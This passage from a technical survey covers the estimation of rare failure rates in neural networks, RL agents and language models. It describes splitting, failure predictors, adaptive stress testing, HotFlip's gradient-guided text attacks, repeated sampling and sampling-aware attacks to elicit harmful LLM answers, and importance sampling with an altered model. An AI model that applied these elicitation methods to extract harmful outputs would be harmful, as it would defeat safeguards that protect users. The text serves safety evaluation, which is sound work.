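The figures for splitting leave out the Markov chain steps, which usually account for most of the computation. For small networks, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples with up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps each. At p = 10⁻⁶, five rounds of 1,000 steps per sample take up to 50 million queries and give an ideal relative error of 7 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 190 million trials to reach the same error, less than four times as many. At p = 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 110 million queries, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 9 × 10¹³ to match its accuracy, more than 800,000 times as many.

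### How accurate is splitting on networks?

Webb and colleagues first tested their splitting method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has only six inputs, so exact verification could establish which of 500 properties it can violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that have one, and none for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples missed violations of eight properties. Where violations were common enough for Monte Carlo to measure, the two methods' estimates agreed.

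They then estimated failure rates under random l-infinity perturbations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with two hidden layers. The splitting estimates again agreed with Monte Carlo wherever 5 billion random samples produced enough failures to compare. On MNIST, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed more steps to reach the same accuracy.

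The linear example suggests why the chain needs more steps in higher dimensions. A step of length σ changes w·δ, the perturbation's component along w, by only about σ/√d. These changes form a random walk, so w·δ takes about d steps to move a distance σ. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as MNIST digits, so the chain should need roughly four times as many steps to become nearly independent of its starting point. Longer steps do not help much, because the chain rejects most of them.

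Memory limits led Webb and colleagues to use only 300 samples per level for a larger network with about 2 million parameters. Even with ideal mixing, that sample size would give a relative error of about 42 per cent at p = 10⁻⁶. Their estimates still closely matched Monte Carlo estimates on a logarithmic scale, where an error of that size is hard to see.

If the chain takes too few steps, its samples stay close to a few early survivors and can miss an entire failure region. Suppose most failures form a narrow spike surrounded by low-loss images, while a smaller group lies at the top of a broad slope. Nearly all early survivors will be on the slope, and later steps cannot cross the low-loss gap to the spike. The estimate will be too low, and repeated runs may agree because they all miss the spike.

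Webb and colleagues suggest, but did not test, replacing the random steps with gradient-based ones, such as those of Langevin or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These methods use gradients to propose longer moves that the chain is still likely to accept, but each gradient requires a backward pass. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *PRBench* that estimators from a 2023 paper by Tit and colleagues use the model's internals and are more efficient than the original splitting method.

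Splitting also needs a stopping rule for when no failures exist, because otherwise the thresholds keep approaching zero and the run never ends. Webb and colleagues report a rate of zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen limit, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. In the linear example at R = 2r, p is about 10⁻¹⁹⁴, so with that limit the method would report zero even though a single gradient step finds a failure.

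### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Splitting does not work if each test returns only "failed" or "passed", because that leaves no score on which to set intermediate thresholds. Uesato and colleagues treated the tests of their simulated driving and humanoid agents as pass-or-fail, although the humanoid's lowest head height during an episode might have served as a score. Instead of splitting, they trained a failure predictor, a network that estimates how likely an agent is to fail from a given starting condition.

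The finished humanoid fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learns from episodes recorded during training, when the agent was weaker. Its inputs include the training stage and the amount of random exploration in the agent's actions, so it can separate how hard a starting condition is from how good the agent was at the time. The overall scale of the predictions doesn't need to be correct, because the search depends only on how they rank starting conditions, and the estimate of p depends only on their relative values.

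To find a failure, the tester draws a large set of starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted failure rate, and repeats with a new set. Evaluating the predictor takes little compute compared with running an episode. Drawing a new set each time also keeps the tester from repeatedly running one starting condition that the predictor has wrongly ranked first.

Estimating p requires a different rule. Let v(x) be the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. The variance of the importance-sampling estimate depends on the average of f(x)²v(x)/q(x)², weighted by q(x), and the proposal that makes this smallest is

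q(x) proportional to f(x)√v(x).

If one starting condition is 100 times as likely as another to cause a failure, the tester should therefore multiply its original probability by a factor only ten times as large. Sampling in direct proportion to v(x) would undersample conditions that rarely cause failures but are numerous enough to contribute much of p. To sample from the square-root proposal, the tester draws x from the original distribution and keeps it with probability √v(x), using the predictor's estimate for v(x).

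| Median number of episodes | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |

For five humanoid agents, the predictor-guided search needed 19 to 56 episodes to find a failure. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, it was about 61 times faster than random testing, which took a median of 77 hours. Driving episodes were less demanding to run, and the corresponding speedup was 27-fold.

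A simpler search reruns the starting conditions that caused failures during training, most recent first. On the humanoid, it took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, but for one of the five agents, none of those conditions caused a failure again. An agent can learn to handle the particular cases it has seen while still failing on similar ones.

The predictor helped less with counting failures than with finding one. Estimating p within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence took 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. The humanoid reduction was 34-fold, compared with about 3,100-fold for finding one failure. Sampling can concentrate on the most obvious weakness when one failure is enough, but it also has to cover the less obvious ones to estimate p.

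Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against plain Monte Carlo runs of 5 million driving and 20 million humanoid episodes, and the results agreed closely. If the predictor had badly underrated an important group of failures, their large weights would have made the estimates unstable. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the predictor covered the important failures of these agents.

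The method relies on weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor may direct the tests away from it. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside the guided estimator and using the plain estimate if the plain run finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help when the new weakness is too rare for random testing to find.

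Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the predictor on a simulated car that had to brake before an obstacle. In the harder of two scenarios, a patch of road with different friction varied in size and position. Over ten searches, random testing took an average of 30,298 episodes to find a failure, and the predictor took 24. The reduction was similar to the one on the humanoid, but the predictor's quality varied greatly between training runs. They attribute this to agents that did not improve steadily, so old failures sometimes predicted new ones poorly.

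They also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, and drew new tests from it. This took an average of six episodes. However, the braking task has only four input variables, and such a mixture would be much harder to fit to images.

### Searching for likely sequences of events

Some failures depend on a sequence of events. Another driver can almost always cause a crash by swerving into a car's path at the last moment, so finding a crash may teach engineers little. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

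Their method uses reinforcement learning, which improves a series of choices by trial and error. It rewards a sequence of events that reaches a failure and penalizes one that ends safely according to how far it was from failing, measured for example by the smallest distance between two aircraft. At every step, it also adds the logarithm of the chosen event's probability, so improbable events lower the total. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities along the sequence.

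A tree search tries different events, estimates the total reward that follows each choice, and returns more often to promising branches while still exploring others. The search controls the simulator's random seeds, and the simulator outputs the probability of each event, the distance from failure and whether a failure has occurred. The search does not need access to the simulator's internal state.

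Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is possible. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations for each, and found failures in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain Monte Carlo found no failures at any of the time limits they tried.

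The 18 per cent is the share of starting positions from which the search found a failing sequence. It depends on how long the search runs and is not a failure rate. Nearly 6 million simulated encounters with a later version of ACAS X gave a failure rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Many of the failures that adaptive stress testing found required unusual behaviour, such as a pilot manoeuvring hard in the direction opposite to the instruction before complying.

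The search still gave useful information about causes. In some three-aircraft encounters, all the aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb, and the system instructed them all to climb at the same rate. They came closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, but the search found it without prior guidance on where to look.

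Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one collision-avoidance system failed and another did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, succeeded, and 39 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded. Large random simulations also favoured ACAS X. The two counts alone could not establish that ACAS X was better, because they include several related sequences from the same starting position and are not weighted by how probable each sequence is.

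### Learned scores and probabilistic robustness

Splitting requires a score, and for some systems a sensible score is hard to write down. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from labelled examples. An encoder network turns each input into a shorter vector, and a "ruler" measures how close that vector is to known failures. Multilevel splitting then uses this measurement in place of the loss. The paper also applies the method to rare harmful outputs of language models.

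One experiment compared five rulers with an existing splitting method and with plain Monte Carlo on 100 MNIST images. Plain Monte Carlo used a million perturbations per image.

| Method | Mean estimated failure rate | Mean absolute error per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo, the reference | 0.00403 | – |
| SCARCE, five rulers | 0.00402 to 0.00403 | about 0.00001 |
| Existing splitting method | 0.00964 | 0.0057 |

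The learned scores removed almost all of the existing method's error, but the failures in this test were not very rare. Plain Monte Carlo needs only about 25,000 trials to measure a rate of 0.004 to within 10 per cent. The result does not establish that SCARCE would be equally accurate at 10⁻⁶. Wang and colleagues attribute the existing method's overestimates to badly set thresholds. Since Webb and colleagues obtained close agreement with Monte Carlo using the ordinary loss, the error may come more from how the existing method was configured here than from any general weakness of splitting.

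SCARCE also needs labelled failures to build a ruler. Wang and colleagues chose the five rulers by testing a larger collection against Monte Carlo on 50 other images. For failures too rare to sample, a tester would have to obtain examples another way and choose a ruler without the Monte Carlo check. If the examples all come from one failure region, the ruler may score failures in other regions as safe.

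The theoretical guarantee limits only overestimates. If the estimated fraction at each level is not too high on average, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the probability it estimates. With δ = 0.05, the estimate could still be up to 20 times too high. It could also be too low by any factor, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

Other researchers use failure rates to compare ways of training models. The *PRBench* benchmark defines an input's probabilistic robustness as the probability that the model still predicts the correct label after a random perturbation, which is 1 − p. It covers 229 models, from small convolutional networks to transformers, trained on seven data sets. Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial training with methods designed to lower the random failure rate.

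In most cases, adversarial training improved both probabilistic robustness and resistance to attacks more than the specialised methods did. The specialised methods were more accurate on unperturbed images and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. One hybrid method had some of the advantages of each approach but took longer to train.

This is consistent with the earlier MNIST result, in which adversarial training made failures in strong random noise more common. Webb and colleagues also found that the effect of adversarial training depended on perturbation size. They trained an MNIST network to resist l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1. The training lowered the network's failure rate under random perturbations of up to 0.2, but when the limit was 0.3, the rate began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data.

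## What changes for text inputs and random outputs?

A search on images can shift every pixel slightly in any direction, but text has no small continuous steps. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. If the text has L tokens (L is the length here, not the loss) and the vocabulary has V, there are about L·V ways to change one token. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so for a text of 20 tokens there are about a million ways to change one token and about 480 billion ways to change two.

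Language models also usually sample their output at random, so the same text can cause a failure on one attempt but not the next.

### Ranking substitutions with a gradient

A text classifier can represent each position as a vector of V entries, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token *a* with token *b* at position i lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to these entries, the loss changes by about

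g(i, b) − g(i, a).

One forward and one backward pass give every entry of g, and so an estimate for each of the L·V changes. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to choose which characters to change in a news article.

The ranking would be exact if the loss were linear in these entries, as in the linear example. On a real network it is only approximate, because the slope can change between one token and another and the search cannot take a shorter step. Changing a single character can greatly alter the network's internal representation of a word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the representation became most similar to those of "moral" and "coral".

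The effect of one substitution also depends on the others. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising altered texts, runs the model on each, computes new gradients and makes another change to each text. Suppose an article has 200 characters from an alphabet of 70, and the search may make 20 changes. This procedure takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while testing every possible change at every stage would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

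The classifier sorted news articles into four topics. HotFlip fooled it on more than 90 per cent of articles by changing up to 10 per cent of the characters, even when success required at least 90 per cent confidence in the wrong topic. A search that tried random character changes succeeded less often. Training on random changes also gave little protection. With no confidence requirement, it lowered HotFlip's success rate from 98.2 to 95.6 per cent, while training on HotFlip's examples lowered it to 69.3 per cent.

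The number of changed tokens can be a poor measure of perturbation size. Human readers classified the altered articles almost as accurately as the originals (85.7 against 87.5 per cent), but replacing the single word "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer too. For a classifier that reads whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two such replacements, they found misclassifications for only 2 per cent of the sentences the model had originally classified correctly.

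### Repeated draws from one input

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Unless the user always takes the most likely token, each input has its own failure rate p, and every output drawn from it is a trial. The geometric law therefore applies to repeated draws from the same input.

Across a collection of inputs, the share that has not yet failed often falls much more slowly than this law suggests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined repeated attempts to get harmful answers to 159 requests from several language models. For each request, the chance of getting no harmful answer fell exponentially with the number of attempts k. For most models, the average of this chance over all requests fell only as a power of k.

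The explanation lies in the inputs with very small failure rates. If f(p) is the density of failure rates across inputs, the share with no failure after k attempts is

S(k) = ∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/k. The result therefore depends only on the shape of f near zero. Suppose that f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there, for some positive constants C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

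S(k) ≈ C k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C Γ(b) k^(−b).

The last integral, which runs from zero to infinity, does not depend on k and equals Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function. The inputs that survive k attempts are mostly those with rates below about 1/k, and the share of such inputs shrinks as k^(−b).

If the failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and S(k) is exactly 1/(k + 1). The table uses a collection with more rates near zero, in which a share √x of the inputs has a failure rate below x. This gives b = ½ and an average rate of one third. The middle column shows the result if every input had that average rate.

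| Attempts per input | No failure yet, every rate one third | No failure yet, rates spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁷⁶ | 0.028 |

A hundred times as many attempts reduces the remaining share only about tenfold in the last column.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the number of attempts implies that the density of failure rates follows a power law near zero. One model in the data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, did not follow a power law. It failed on every request within the sampling limit, so it had no group of requests with extremely low failure rates to slow the decline.

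In any finite collection of inputs, the power law must eventually end. If every input can fail, the one with the smallest failure rate comes to dominate, and the decline becomes exponential again. If some inputs never fail, the curve levels off. Clean draws are not enough to distinguish these cases, so extending the curve requires an assumption about failure rates too small to measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues make that assumption explicit by fitting a distribution to the failure rates. They count the inputs with no failures in n draws and choose a distribution that gives the same share of inputs a failure rate below 1/n. They then use the integral for S(k) to predict the curve at larger k. On artificial data with a known exponent b, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes.

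### Forecasting the worst input in a larger set

A developer may test a thousand inputs before releasing a model that will receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the small set to forecast the highest failure rate in the larger one. They call an input's failure rate its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

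which rises with p. For many distributions, extreme-value theory predicts that the share of inputs scoring above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is large enough. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line, c − aψ. Setting the share equal to 1/n gives the score that one input in n exceeds:

ψₙ = (ln n + c)/a.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In terms of the failure rate p, the line implies that −ln p for the highest-scoring of n inputs shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/a).

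For example, suppose one input in 100 has a failure rate above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. Multiplying n by ten has halved the exponent, so the method forecasts a rate of 10⁻² for one input in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 inputs with one output sampled for each would almost certainly find no failures, yet a set of 100,000 inputs would probably contain one that fails about a tenth of the time.

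Measuring a rate of 10⁻⁸ by repeated draws would be impractical. In most tests, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of a specific harmful output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single forward pass. This understates the full failure rate, because the model could express the same harmful content in other words.

They tested the forecasts on requests for hazardous chemical and biological information, mostly using 100 to 1,000 inputs to predict results for 10,000 or more. The table gives the mean error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

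| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure rate in the larger set | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs with a rate above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any failure, with one draw per input | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 per cent must have missed by an average factor of more than 2,000, averaging on a log scale. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test inputs to 1.3 with 1,000.

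The line through the top ten underestimated the highest rate 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the normal distribution. Some error is unavoidable because the highest rate in a set depends on which inputs happen to be in it. Even if a tester knew the exact rate that one input in n exceeds, the highest rate among n random inputs would exceed it 63 per cent of the time.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues measured failure rates by drawing 100 to 500 outputs per input. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed one half.

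A forecast can fail if the test set is too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. If one input in 50,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous type, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and its ten highest scores won't reflect that type. Those ten scores also vary by chance between test sets. The method assumes that test inputs and later inputs come from the same distribution, so it does not cover users who change their requests after seeing how the model responds.

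### Changing the input or drawing more outputs

A searcher who needs only one failure can use computation either to raise p by changing the input or to draw more outputs. The better choice depends on how large p is at the start.

Suppose the budget allows either 1,000 draws from the original input, or a search that raises p, the probability that a single output is a failure, to 0.5, followed by one draw. If p starts at 0.005, the 1,000 draws find at least one failure 99.3 per cent of the time, while searching first finds one only half the time. If p starts at 10⁻⁵, the 1,000 draws find a failure only about 1 per cent of the time, so searching first is better.

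*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten et al., 2025) treats this as a choice of how many times to change the input and how many outputs to draw after each change, within a fixed compute budget. Most earlier methods used nearly all their computation to change the input and tested a single output at the end. In one, that output accounted for less than 0.01 per cent of the computation.

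One study compared different ways to divide the computing budget for five existing methods, using four open-weight models and 100 harmful requests. Drawing more outputs reduced the computation needed for the same success rate by up to a factor of 100, and raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with equal computation. It could also change which of two models appeared safer, so a test that takes only the most likely output may rank models wrongly.

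Beyer and colleagues found that many methods of changing the input had little effect on how harmful the outputs were, which helps explain why sampling more outputs was so efficient.

Repeated draws also give the automatic judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, it will report at least one false failure in 39 per cent of tests with 500 draws. Beyer and colleagues used a judge designed to have a low false-positive rate, but a tester should still check the reported failures.

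### Estimating failure rates over random inputs

Forecasts extrapolate from ordinary samples, while importance sampling draws more failures and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied importance sampling to random inputs with a deterministic output. It estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token when the input tokens came from a specified distribution.

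Their simpler importance sampler turns a ranking like HotFlip's into a proposal distribution. It multiplies each token's original probability by exp(s/T), where s is the average gradient entry for that token at that position and T controls the strength of the change. It still draws each position independently, so it cannot favour matching pairs when the target is likely only if the last two input tokens match. Another version can favour them because it uses a Markov chain to draw whole inputs according to the target's score.

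Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on targets with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling. The reference rates came from 4.3 billion random inputs. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, a sample of that size yields only about four failures, so the reference rate has a relative error of nearly 50 per cent.

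In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that these importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton had used the known true rates to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but a tester would not have those rates in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and apply multilevel splitting to the model's activations.

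The best estimator depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting beat the best earlier activation method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. This form of splitting also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so its estimate can be wrong if that distribution does not match the real one.

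### Importance sampling over random outputs

A fixed input with random outputs needs a different proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a paper from September, use a copy of the language model with slightly altered weights. The altered model produces the rare event more often, and each output that contains the event counts as

p(y₁)/q(y₁) × p(y₂)/q(y₂) × … × p(y_L)/q(y_L),

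where p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give each token, given the tokens before it. As with image inputs, small differences multiply: if each of 50 factors is 1.1, the output counts 117 times.

Let h be the share of the altered model's outputs that contain the event. The relative variance per draw is then

(1 − h)/h + χ²/h,

where χ² measures how unevenly the altered model covers the different ways the event can happen. It is zero if every output containing the event has the same weight. In the earlier linear example, with the noise centred on the boundary, h was one half and the relative variance was 5.39. Missed draws contributed only 1 of that, and unequal weights contributed the other 4.39.

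At the start of training, almost no outputs contain the event, so the altered model has little to learn from. Yang and colleagues use a separate score that gives a signal on every output, such as the average log-probability of the target token. A penalty keeps the altered model's next-token probabilities close to the original model's, and the training procedure strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

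The tests covered 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of one particular token anywhere in the output. To estimate the probability of such an event, one can add up the probabilities that the original model gives the token at each step until it first appears. This estimate is unbiased even if the token never appears, and it produced reliable reference rates down to 10⁻⁹.

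The table shows how many draws GPT-2 Small needed for 95 per cent of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column is the compute used by plain sampling divided by the total compute used by importance sampling, including training.

| Event | Rate | Plain draws | Importance-sampling draws | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in an output of 50, average of ten events | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
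| Three tokens in order, output of 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order, output of 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three common tokens in order, output of 10 | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |

The plain sampling figures follow the 3/p rule, because an estimate based on no failures is zero, which is never within a factor of ten of the true probability. Training took 38,400 outputs for each single-token event, which is small compared with 92 million draws but far more than the 1,156 needed for the common tokens. For those common tokens, importance sampling used about 59 times as many outputs as plain sampling.

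For a typical single-token event with a rate below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, 95 per cent of estimates made with only 128 draws after training were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate. The method was less efficient on Gemma-2. For 10-token outputs with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, it needed an average of 1,445 draws on Gemma-2, compared with 349 on GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be one reason.

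They also tested a Markov chain method by Dorman and colleagues on the same kind of event, with somewhat more computation. The method was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no events with rates below about 10⁻⁵.

A token's probability is an unusually good guide to whether the token will appear. For a failure such as an agent deleting important data, a tester might have to guide the search with the probability of a delete command, which many harmless outputs also contain. Yang and colleagues expect a guide this broad mainly to waste draws. A guide that misses some routes to the failure is more dangerous, because the estimate can be far too low without warning. This happened in the linear example, where the proposal missed the second boundary.
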